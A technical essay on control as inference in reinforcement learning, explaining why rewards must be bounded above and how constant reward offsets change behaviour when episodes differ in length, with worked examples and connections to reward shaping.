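# Why control as inference needs rewards bounded above, and how constant reward offsets change behaviour in episodes of varying length

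## Rewards, episodes and the probability of optimality

Control as inference treats decision problems as problems of probability. Researchers build a probability model of everything an agent might do, condition on every step having been optimal, and infer which behaviour is then likely, instead of searching directly for the best course of action. They use this approach in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, both to design learning algorithms and to infer what people want from what they do. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system could also control one.

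Control as inference defines the probability that a step was optimal as exp(reward). A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can exceed zero. When some rewards are positive, researchers often subtract a constant from all of them.

### A robot and a door

A robot stands in a corridor, two squares from a door. Once a second it either steps forward or waits. Its *state*, $s$, is the square it stands on, and its *action*, $a$, is the step or the wait. Its *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward*, $r(s,a)$, is a number assigned to each action. The designer has set it to −1 until the robot reaches the door, so taking longer lowers the total reward. The *dynamics*, $p(s'|s,a)$, give the probability of each next state. In this corridor they are deterministic, so a step forward always succeeds. A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is the full record of states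 and actions.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. It is −2 if the robot walks straight to the door and −3 if it waits once on the way. Many algorithms also multiply the reward $t$ steps after the first by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite, and it favours rewards that come early. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step, even if the task itself has no end. Levine builds this into the dynamics by giving every action a probability of $1-\gamma$ of leading to a state where the reward is zero from then on.

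An *episode* is one run of the task. The door is a *terminal state*, because reaching it ends the episode. Learning algorithms need the *value* of a state, meaning the expected return from there onward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used library of test environments, sets the value of a terminal state to zero because no reward follows it.

Episodes of different lengths are awkward to handle in equations. The usual solution is to add an *absorbing state*, which every action leads back to. The robot enters this state when it passes through the door, and the episode can then be extended to any length. Murphy uses "terminal state" and "absorbing state" as synonyms for a state that leads to itself with a reward of zero. The terms are worth distinguishing because the zero reward is a convention. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement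 Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) instead pads finished episodes with an absorbing state whose reward the algorithm has to learn.

*Truncation* stops a run before the task has ended, as when the experimenter switches the robot off after 100 seconds, wherever it happens to be. A robot one square short of the door still had a reward of −1 to come. An algorithm that sets the remaining value to zero at that point treats being switched off as if it were reaching the door. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued for using an estimate of the remaining value instead, and Towers and colleagues recommend the same. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for reinforcement learning, also keeps the distinction, using a zero successor value for termination and a continuation value supplied by the user for truncation.

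### The optimality variable

Now attach to each step $t$ a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, the *optimality variable*, with

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

In the corridor, each action before the door has a probability of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ of being optimal, and each step in the absorbing state, where the reward is zero, has a probability of one. Nobody observes these variables. Levine concedes that the definition may look arbitrary at first and defends it by the result it leads to. Let the run last $T$ steps, counting any in the absorbing state, and condition on all of them being optimal:

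$$
\begin{aligned}
p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) &\propto p(\tau, O_{1:T}=1) \\
&= p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\exp(r(s_t,a_t)) \\
&= \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Bayes' rule without its denominator, which is the same for every trajectory. The second line is the joint probability written out, and the third collects the exponentials. Each trajectory therefore gets a weight equal to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Dividing a weight by the sum of all the weights, the *partition function* $Z$, gives the trajectory's probability. The derivation omits the *action prior*, the probability of each action before any conditioning. Levine takes it to be equal for all actions, so over a fixed number of steps it multiplies every trajectory's weight by the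 same amount.

With $T = 3$, the robot in the corridor has eight possible action sequences, because it chooses between two actions at each step. Two of these sequences go straight to the door and have a return of −2. They differ only in the third action, which has no effect in the absorbing state. The other six have a return of −3. A robot choosing at random goes straight to the door a quarter of the time. After conditioning on optimality, the direct route has a total weight of $2e^{-2}$ against $6e^{-3}$ for everything else, so its probability rises to 47.5 per cent.

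That is still a rather aimless robot. How aimless depends on the size of the rewards, and many authors control it with a *temperature*, $\alpha$:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\alpha).$$

The robot takes the direct route 35 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 2$ and 71 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability of the direct route approaches one and the problem reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. The temperature makes the trade-off explicit, but Levine points out that it adds no generality, since dividing every reward by $\alpha$ has the same effect.

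### From a reward to behaviour

What the corridor example did was compute behaviour from a reward. In larger problems nobody can list the trajectories, so Levine works backwards from the last step, finding for each state and action the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal. The logarithm of that probability is $Q(s,a)$, and the matching quantity for a state alone is $V(s)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and deterministic dynamics they obey

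$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

and the policy is $\pi(a|s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. These are the standard equations of dynamic programming, except that a "soft" maximum over actions replaces the hard one. When one action is far better than the rest, the two nearly coincide.

This no longer holds when the dynamics are random. Suppose the robot makes a single choice, at the start, between a safe route with a return of −2 and a shortcut across a loose plank. Half the time the plank holds and the return is −1; otherwise it breaks and the robot falls into a pit, for a return of −100. The shortcut's expected return is −50.5, far worse than the safe route's. But the chance that every step is optimal is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ on the safe route and $\tfrac12 e^{-1} + \tfrac12 e^{-100} \approx 0.184$ on the shortcut, so the exact posterior gives the shortcut a probability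 of 58 per cent.

The problem is that conditioning on optimality alters the plank's behaviour as well as the robot's, because the plank almost certainly held if everything went well. The exact calculation replaces $V(s')$ with $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')]$, which one very good outcome can dominate however bad the others are. Gleave and Toyer, who use a similar example from Ziebart's thesis, describe the error as letting the agent obtain the outcome it prefers for a "log cost". Here the log cost of a plank that holds is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is less than the one unit of reward that the shortcut saves.

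The remedy is a *variational* approximation. One restricts attention to trajectory distributions in which the dynamics are the true ones and only the policy is free, and picks the policy whose distribution lies closest to the exact posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The dynamics terms now appear on both sides and cancel, and what remains to be maximised is

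$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big].$$

The second term is the *entropy* of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The full objective is the one used in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, including the popular soft actor-critic algorithm. The equation for $Q$ now contains the plain average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. With $\alpha = 1$, $Q$ is −50.5 for the plank and −2 for the safe route, so the robot steps on the plank about once in $10^{21}$ tries.

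The exact and variational versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic and the policy can take any form, but they are different problems when the dynamics are random. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the variational step as converting inference into a regularised control problem. This description is fair because the resulting policy no longer follows from conditioning alone. A claim about one version may therefore not hold for the other.

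### From behaviour to a reward

The same model also runs the other way. In *inverse reinforcement learning* the reward is unknown, and the data are demonstrations by someone who presumably had one in mind. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum entropy form of it in 2008. It assumes that, under deterministic dynamics, people choose trajectories with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

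and it looks for the reward that makes the observed trajectories most likely. In Levine's terms, the demonstrations are data in which every optimality variable is true, and the task is to learn the function $p(O_t=1|s_t,a_t)$ that fits them.

People do not act optimally, and the exponential form allows for that. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a closely related model in which the demonstrator acts almost at random when the options differ little in expected return, and almost always takes the best action when it is much better. Every possible demonstration has nonzero probability, so one poor demonstration does not rule out an otherwise good hypothesis about the reward.

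If a person in the three-second corridor incurs an unknown penalty $c$ for each step before the door, the model gives the direct route a probability of $1/(1+3e^{-c})$. If the person walks straight to the door in nine runs out of ten, the best-fitting penalty is $c = \log 27 \approx 3.3$. If they do so in only a quarter of the runs, as a person indifferent to the door would, the best fit is $c = 0$. More complicated rewards have no such formula, so the algorithm adjusts the reward iteratively. Gleave and Toyer show that each adjustment compares an average over the demonstrations with an average over the behaviour that the current reward would produce. Computing the second average requires solving the forward problem again, exactly or approximately, for every adjustment.

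Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and some of them lead to different behaviour in states that the demonstrator never visited. Fitting a reward with the exact posterior also carries over the optimism about loose planks, because it treats people as if they could partly control chance. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this optimism in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, and Levine observes that the resulting algorithm is identical to the variational one.

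### A reward above zero

Every reward so far has been zero or less. Suppose the designer instead gives the robot a reward of +1 for the action that takes it through the door. The probability that this action was optimal is then $e^1 \approx 2.72$ according to the formula, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The literature has mostly treated the upper bound on rewards as a technicality. Levine remarks in a footnote that subtracting the maximum reward gives an "exactly equivalent" reward. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a set of university lecture notes, assume negative rewards "without much" loss of generality. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) subtracts a constant to keep the likelihood at most one, while *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) leaves the exponential unchanged and calls values above one harmless for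 the inference itself. But the robot in the corridor partly controls how many steps it takes to reach the door, and subtracting a constant from every step's reward lowers the total more over three steps than over two. So what goes wrong when exp(reward) exceeds one, and does subtracting a constant change what the robot does?

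## Why exp(reward) must not exceed one, and the ways to meet or avoid the requirement

The two probabilities of a yes-or-no variable must add up to one. For a step with a reward of 2, the definition gives $p(O_t=1)=e^2\approx 7.39$, which leaves $p(O_t=0)\approx -6.39$. Levine therefore assumes that rewards are always negative, though a reward of zero is also valid. Changing the temperature $\alpha$ does not help, because $\exp(r/\alpha)$ exceeds one whenever $r$ is positive.

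How much it matters that exp(reward) exceeds one depends on what one conditions on. Take an agent that is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with rewards of 2 and −1. Conditioning on $O=1$ gives the better action a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^{-1})$, or 95.3 per cent, which is sensible even though the model is invalid. This calculation doesn't use the model's negative probability of $O=0$ for the better action, $1-e^2=-6.39$. Conditioning on $O=0$ does use it, and gives the better action a probability of $-6.39/(-6.39+0.63)$, or 111 per cent, and the worse one −11 per cent.

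Control as inference normally conditions on $O=1$ at every step, so it rarely uses $O=0$. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2021) is an exception, because it trains a robot's controller towards the behaviour inferred from $O=1$ and away from the behaviour inferred from $O=0$. The probabilities of $O=1$ and $O=0$ must therefore both lie between 0 and 1, and the paper's starting definition subtracts the maximum reward before taking the exponential.

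### Subtracting the maximum

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, repeats the advice in Levine's footnote and writes that the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Neither proves this, but the proof is short.

Let every trajectory have exactly $T$ steps, and let $p(\tau)$ be its probability before conditioning. Its weight is $W(\tau)=p(\tau)\exp\big(\tfrac1\alpha\sum_t r_t\big)$. Now add a constant $c$ to the reward of every step:

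$$
W_c(\tau) = p(\tau)\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+c)\Big) = e^{cT/\alpha}\,W(\tau).
$$

The partition function gains the same factor, $Z_c = e^{cT/\alpha}Z$, which cancels when one divides:

$$
\frac{W_c(\tau)}{Z_c}=\frac{W(\tau)}{Z}.
$$

With $c=-r_{\max}$ no reward exceeds zero, and every trajectory keeps its probability. This is stronger than Rawat's statement, which concerns only the policy.

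When every episode has length $T$, adding a constant $c$ to each reward leaves the policy unchanged even if the dynamics are random, because the constant does not affect $p(\tau)$. The variational version also keeps the same optimal policy, since its objective changes by $cT$ for every policy. Discounting the rewards replaces $cT$ with $c(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$, which is still the same for every trajectory. The equations for $Q$ and $V$ lead to the same result. Without discounting, both change by $c(T-t+1)$ at step $t$ for every state and action, and the policy depends only on their difference. *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, where all episodes have the same length, justifies its own subtraction by noting that all the values at a given step shift equally.

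The argument relies on the constant being added the same number of times in every trajectory. A three-step run in the corridor illustrates this, with a reward of +1 for the action that takes the robot through the door and −1 for any other action before it. Two of the eight action sequences go straight to the door, for a return of 0. Two arrive one step late, for a return of −1, and the remaining four never arrive, for a return of −3. The weights add up to $2+2e^{-1}+4e^{-3}\approx 2.93$, so the direct route has a probability of 68 per cent.

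Subtracting the maximum reward of 1 at every step changes the returns to −3, −4 and −6. Every weight shrinks by a factor of $e^3$, so the direct route still has a probability of 68 per cent. But its return is −3 only because the subtraction also applies to its third step, which the robot spends in the absorbing state. If we subtract 1 only until the robot reaches the door, the factor depends on the length of the route and no longer cancels.

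Levine's tutorial fixes $T$ at the outset, so the footnote is correct in context. But the footnote does not mention that $T$ is fixed, and someone who reads it alone could easily miss this condition.

### Which rewards give a posterior at all

The bound makes $\exp(r/\alpha)$ a probability. Computing a posterior takes less than that. One divides by the partition function, so the partition function has to be finite. For a single choice, with prior $p(a)$, this means

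$$
Z=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(a)}\big[\exp(r(a)/\alpha)\big]<\infty .
$$

An upper bound on the reward guarantees that the average $Z$ of $\exp(r/\alpha)$ is finite, because if $r(a)\le M$ for every action, the average cannot exceed $e^{M/\alpha}$. However, $Z$ can also be finite when the reward is unbounded. Suppose the action is a real number drawn from a standard normal distribution before conditioning, and the reward equals the action. Then $\exp(r)$ is greater than 1 half of the time, and subtracting a constant from the reward cannot bring it to 1 or below for every action, because the reward has no maximum. Yet $Z=\exp(1/(2\alpha^2))$, which is finite at every temperature because the tail of the normal distribution falls off faster than the exponential weight grows. At $\alpha=1$, $Z$ is about 1.65, and conditioning moves the mean of the normal distribution from 0 to 1 without changing its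 spread.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* uses the same calculation when it combines the exponential likelihood with Gaussian rewards. The expectation has a closed form, and conditioning shifts the mean without changing the variance.

A fatter tail is less forgiving. Suppose the action is a positive number with prior density $e^{-a}$, and the reward again equals the action. Then

$$
Z=\int_0^\infty e^{-a}\,e^{a/\alpha}\,da=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\quad\text{if }\alpha>1,
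$$

and the integral is infinite if $\alpha\le 1$. The posterior mean is also $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. It is 2 at a temperature of 2, 11 at a temperature of 1.1 and 101 at a temperature of 1.01. At $\alpha=1$ the two exponentials cancel, every positive number gets the same weight, and no probability distribution looks like that. Subtracting a constant from the reward is useless here, because it multiplies an infinite integral by a positive number. With a tail that falls off as a power of $a$, such as a prior density of $1/a^2$ for $a\ge1$, the integral diverges at every temperature.

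The guarantee for bounded rewards assumes that the prior is a probability distribution, but with continuous actions people often leave the prior out and integrate $\exp(r/\alpha)$ over all actions. If every real number is a possible action and every action has a reward of zero, the integral is infinite even though each step is optimal with probability one.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, deal with both conditions. They work with costs, as control engineers usually do, and assume that no cost is negative. The likelihood $\exp(-\eta C)$, with $\eta$ an inverse temperature, is then at most one without subtracting anything. To recover an arbitrary control problem, they start from a uniform policy, and they note in a footnote that this formally requires the set of actions to be finite or bounded.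 When they learn with continuous actions, they also have to choose functions whose exponential they can integrate, such as a quadratic in the action that curves downwards, which makes the policy Gaussian.

Each of these integrals covers a single choice among actions. Even when all of them are finite, a sum over trajectories of unlimited length can diverge.

### Weights that are not probabilities

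If the posterior only needs a finite total, we can give up the claim that $\exp(r)$ is a probability. Levine describes how to do this with *undirected factors*, which are non-negative numbers attached to combinations of variables in a probability model. These factors can exceed one because we divide by the total at the end. If $\exp(r(s,a))$ is such a factor, a value of 7.39 is allowed. The factor for $O_t=0$ can take any non-negative value, since we never condition on it. We can also delete the optimality variables and keep a factor on states and actions alone, which gives the *conditional random field* that Ziebart used in 2010. The inference equations stay the same.

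The main loss is the meaning of the intermediate quantities. With factors above one, $\exp(Q(s,a))$ is only a relative weight, not a probability. The corridor with the +1 reward has an average weight of $2.93/8\approx 0.37$ over the eight sequences. Although it is below one, this average is not a probability of success, because subtracting the maximum reward from the reward at every step changes it to 0.018 without altering any trajectory's share. An undirected model also cannot be used to simulate the optimality variables or to infer what the agent probably did if it failed.

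Many current papers get a similar effect by writing "proportional to" where Levine has an equals sign. *FLAG* (2026), which presents a method for training policies by maximum entropy reinforcement learning, does this with a discounted sum of rewards over an endless trajectory. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) does it with an undiscounted sum over a finite trajectory, and has a single optimality variable for the whole trajectory. The proportionality sign leaves out one constant factor per trajectory, which cancels even when trajectories differ in length, unlike a constant applied at every step. For the likelihood to be a probability, the omitted constant must be small enough that the best trajectory's likelihood is at most one, which is possible only if returns are bounded above.

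We can also avoid the requirement by treating $\exp(r)$ as a probability density, which can exceed one. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre. We replace the yes-or-no variable with a measurement $y_t$, observed at some value $y^*$, and set its density there to $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$. Such a density always exists, because a uniform distribution on an interval of width $e^{-r}$ around $y^*$ has that height. A reward of 2 corresponds to an interval about 0.14 wide.

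This removes the bound, but densities depend on units. If $y$ is a length, changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which subtracts $\log 100\approx 4.6$ from the reward of every step. The reward therefore still contains an arbitrary constant, now set by the choice of units. At a fixed horizon this constant cancels, by the proof above.

### Replacing the exponential

The remaining options keep a literal probability and change the formula for it. The oldest rescales the reward linearly:

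$$
p(O=1\mid s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.
$$

This approach treats the reward itself as a probability, so the reward needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to analyse Hinton's relative payoff procedure, a learning rule for one-off choices. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the probability of each action by the action's average payoff and renormalises. By mapping the rule onto expectation–maximisation, a standard iterative method for fitting models with unobserved variables, they showed conditions under which it is guaranteed to raise the average return, even when it changes the parameters a lot in a single step.

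The choice of lower bound affects how quickly the agent comes to favour the better action. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 2, and the agent starts out indifferent. With a range from 0 to 2, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 1, so the odds of the better action double in each round and its probability passes 99 per cent after 7 rounds. If a cautious designer sets the lower bound at −10, the likelihoods are 0.917 and 1, and passing 99 per cent takes 53 rounds. The exponential likelihood favours the better action by a factor of $e$ in either case.

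Longer problems raise another difficulty. Conditioning on every step multiplies the likelihoods, and a product of rescaled rewards does not depend on their sum alone. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, while rewards of 1 and 0 give zero. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the product by conditioning on one reward only, at the end of a run of random length. If the length is $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, the probability of success is

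$$
\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}\,\mathbb{E}[r_T]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{T}r_T\Big].
$$

Maximising this probability is ordinary reward maximisation with no entropy term, so this model does not produce the softened policies of maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

A *logistic* likelihood, $p(O=1)=1/(1+e^{-r})$, needs no bound on the reward because it always lies between zero and one. For very negative rewards it is almost the same as $e^r$, and for large positive ones it levels off, so that rewards of 5 and 10 give 0.993 and 0.99995. Because of this levelling off, adding a constant to every reward changes the posterior even in a single choice, which never happens with the exponential. If two actions have rewards of 0 and 1, the second's likelihood is 1.46 times the first's. Subtracting 10 from both rewards raises this ratio to 2.72, and adding 10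 to both lowers it to 1.00003.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* derives both forms for the same problem and compares them in simulation. An agent chooses 200 times among four options. The average payoff of each option drifts at random, and each payout adds noise on top. The measure is regret, the discounted payoff that the agent loses by not knowing the current averages, so lower is better. The results are averages over 1,000 runs:

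| Agent | Drift and noise both differ between options | Only noise differs | Only drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential likelihood | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Logistic likelihood | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The exponential agent did worse than an agent that never explores. Both inference agents score an option by its estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. Under the exponential likelihood, the bonus is the variance of the agent's belief about the option divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 20 times the variance with $\gamma=0.95$. A variance of 25, or a standard deviation of only 5, therefore gives a bonus of 500. The logistic bonus for the same variance is at most about 4.

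The exponential form also handles noise badly, because noise enters its likelihood only as a constant, which cancels. The bonus therefore cannot distinguish uncertainty that more observations would reduce from uncertainty that would remain.

The table is not evidence for the bound, because subtracting a constant from all the payoffs would shrink the exponential likelihood at every step but leave the bonus at 500. The problem is that the exponential curve never levels off. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the logistic bonus includes a scale factor of one half and the exponential bonus has none. A smaller exponential bonus might have done better, but it still would not have distinguished drift from noise.

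The drawback of the logistic form is that its backward recursion, unlike the exponential's, cannot be computed exactly. *Not all uncertainty is alike* lists nine approximations used to reach a usable formula.

### When nobody knows the maximum

Often a designer doesn't know the maximum reward, only a ceiling $M$ that no reward exceeds. At a fixed horizon, subtracting $M$ instead gives the same posterior, because the proof works for any constant. However, if $M$ is above the maximum by $\delta$, the *evidence*, which is the probability that all $T$ steps are optimal, is multiplied by $e^{-\delta T/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 steps, this factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

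Whether slack matters depends on the algorithm. The simplest way to draw from the posterior is *rejection sampling*, which simulates a run from the prior, tosses a weighted coin for each optimality variable, and keeps the run only if every coin comes up "optimal". The proportion of runs kept equals the evidence. In the three-step corridor, subtracting the maximum reward keeps one run in 55, and subtracting a further 0.1 per step keeps one in 74. Over 100 steps, the same slack requires 22,000 times as many simulations for every run kept. Slack does not affect backward recursion or methods that compute with ratios of weights.

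*What Information Buys in Active Inference* deliberately sets its reward ceiling higher than the real rewards require. These lie between 0 and 1, but the algorithm subtracts 2 because it also uses an imaginary state with a reward of 2 to make untried actions look attractive. With real rewards, the evidence therefore falls by at least a factor of $e^{\beta}$ per step, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. This does no harm because the agent plans by backward recursion.

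A guess that is too low is worse for a sampler. For an action whose reward exceeds the guess, the coin would need a probability above one, so in practice it always comes up "optimal", which is equivalent to capping the reward at the guess. With a guess of 1, actions with rewards of 1 and 3 become equally likely, although the second should be $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the first. For a reward without a maximum, such as the Gaussian one above, every guess is too low for some action, even though the posterior exists.

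When we condition on failure, the probability of each action depends on the upper bound $M$ we subtract from the rewards, even if that bound is valid. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and −1, subtracting 2 makes the better action certain to succeed, so a failure must have come from the worse one. Subtracting 3 also gives valid probabilities, but now a failure came from the better action 39 per cent of the time. The constant does not cancel as it does when we condition on success, because $1-\exp(r-M)$ does not split into a factor for $r$ and a factor for $M$.

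Kobayashi and Yoshizawa face this problem with the values of states, whose maximum $C$ they call generally unknown. Their rule weights each observed action by its likelihood ratio under success minus its likelihood ratio under failure:

$$
e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}-\frac{1-e^{(Q-C)/\alpha}}{1-e^{(V-C)/\alpha}}.
$$

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa multiply this by $1-e^{(V-C)/\alpha}$, which removes every term containing $C$ and leaves $e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}-1$. The result is still positive for actions better than the state's own value and negative for worse ones. But the multiplier depends on the state. At $\alpha=1$, it is 0.95 for a state whose value is 3 below the maximum and 0.095 for one whose value is 0.1 below. The rule they use therefore gives the higher-value state about a tenth of the influence, relative to the other state, that it would have under the original objective.

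## What a constant offset does when episodes differ in length

Any agent whose actions can lead to a terminal state has some control over how long its episode lasts. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversations vary in length partly because of its own replies. In such tasks the offset applies to more rewards in some trajectories than in others. Let $T(\tau)$ be the number of steps before trajectory $\tau$ ends, and suppose the agent earns nothing afterwards. Adding $c$ to every reward before the end changes the trajectory's weight to

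$$
W_c(\tau)=e^{cT(\tau)/\alpha}\,W(\tau).
$$

The extra factor now depends on the trajectory, so it survives division by the partition function. For two trajectories with lengths $T_1$ and $T_2$,

$$
\frac{W_c(\tau_1)}{W_c(\tau_2)}=e^{c(T_1-T_2)/\alpha}\;\frac{W(\tau_1)}{W(\tau_2)}.
$$

A negative offset therefore makes short trajectories more likely and a positive one makes long trajectories more likely, whatever the task is.

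### Two routes

Suppose a robot makes a single choice between two routes. The short route takes two steps and earns 1 per step, for a return of 2. The long route takes five steps and earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 2.5. With $\alpha=1$, the odds in favour of the long route are $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, so the robot takes it 62 per cent of the time.

These rewards are positive, so the designer subtracts the maximum reward of 1 from the reward at every step. The returns become 0 for the short route and −2.5 for the long one. The odds of the long route fall to $e^{-2.5}\approx0.08$, because the subtraction divides them by $e$ for each of the route's three extra steps. The robot now takes the long route about 8 per cent of the time.

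The two routes are equally likely when $2+2c=2.5+5c$, which gives $c=-1/6$. Keeping every reward at or below zero requires an offset of −1 or lower, so a constant that stops applying when the episode ends can't both satisfy the bound and keep the long route more likely. Changing the temperature $\alpha$ doesn't help. The odds of the long route are $\exp((0.5+3c)/\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ affects how strongly the robot prefers one route but not which one it prefers. At $\alpha=0.5$, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers these odds from 2.72 to 0.007.

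When episodes differ in length, overestimating the maximum reward to be safe also changes the posterior. Subtracting 1.1 instead of 1 from each reward multiplies the odds of the long route by a further $e^{-0.3}\approx0.74$.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step multiplies the probability of each episode length $T$ by $e^{cT/\alpha}$, up to normalisation. For a small offset, the average length changes by roughly $c/\alpha$ times the variance of the length. If episode lengths have a standard deviation of 30 steps and $\alpha=1$, an offset of −0.01 shortens the average episode by about 9 steps.

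The discussion so far applies to the exact posterior. In ordinary reinforcement learning and in the variational version, the offset changes the objective for a policy $\pi$ by $c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$, so it rewards or penalises expected duration, depending on its sign. If the agent's only reward is −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest path. Changing the reward to −2 per step leaves that policy optimal. Adding 2 to the original reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy then avoids the goal for as long as it can.

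### Discounting turns the offset into a payment for stopping

With a discount factor below one, the offset adds a geometric sum to the return:

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c=\frac{c(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^T\left(\frac{-c}{1-\gamma}\right).
$$

The first term on the right is the same for every trajectory, so it has no effect on behaviour. The second is a single reward of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ at time $T$, when the episode ends. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=-1$, this reward is +100, because losing 1 per step for ever gives a return of −100 and ending the episode avoids that loss.

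If discounting represents a chance of stopping at each step, as in Levine's version, an agent that never ends the episode itself can expect to last 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. Its incentive to end the episode is the total offset it would avoid over those steps.

At the fork, the payment comes after two steps on the short route, when it is worth $100\times0.99^2=98.01$, and after five on the long route, when it is worth 95.10. The difference of 2.91 is close to the 3 that the offset produces without discounting. Discounting matters more when episodes are long. Between an episode of 10 steps and one of 1,000, an offset of −1 makes a difference of 990 without discounting and about 90 with $\gamma=0.99$. With this offset and discount factor, the difference cannot exceed 100 for any two episode lengths.

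An effect of this size can easily outweigh the task's own rewards. Suppose a robot receives 10 for the step that reaches a goal, −50 for falling into a pit, and 0 for any other step. Both events end the episode, the goal is eight steps away, the pit is one step away, and $\gamma=0.99$. Walking to the goal has a return of 9.3 and falling into the pit has a return of −50, so walking to the goal is better. Subtracting the maximum reward of 10 from every step gives each ordinary step a reward of −10. The walk includes seven such steps, so its return falls to −67.9, while the pit's return falls only to −60, and the best policy is now to jump into the pit.

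### The constant offset as a potential

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning, and its literature deals with a closely related problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer uses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential on every step:

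$$
F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).
$$

Along a trajectory, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out what remains when the trajectory stops after $T$ steps. The return changes by

$$
\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).
$$

The final potential can affect the policy because the agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends, but the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot, since the agent has not acted yet.

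If every state, including the terminal ones, has the same potential $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$, the shaping reward is $-(1-\gamma)\Phi=c$ on every step. A constant offset is therefore shaping by a constant potential, and the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is the reward for stopping. With $c=-1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the potential is 100 everywhere, so the agent in effect receives a reward of 100 when the episode ends.

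Grześ sets the potential to zero at whatever state ends the trajectory, so the final potential no longer affects the return. For a constant offset, this means the last step's offset is $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$. In the example, the offset is −1 on every step except the last, where it is −100. Its discounted total is −100 for every episode length, so it no longer favours stopping or carrying on.

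The alternative is to keep the potential at 100 after the episode ends. This works only if the agent keeps losing 1 per step forever in the absorbing state, which also makes its total loss from the first step 100. A nonzero terminal potential is therefore safe if the offset continues after the end, but not if all rewards stop there.

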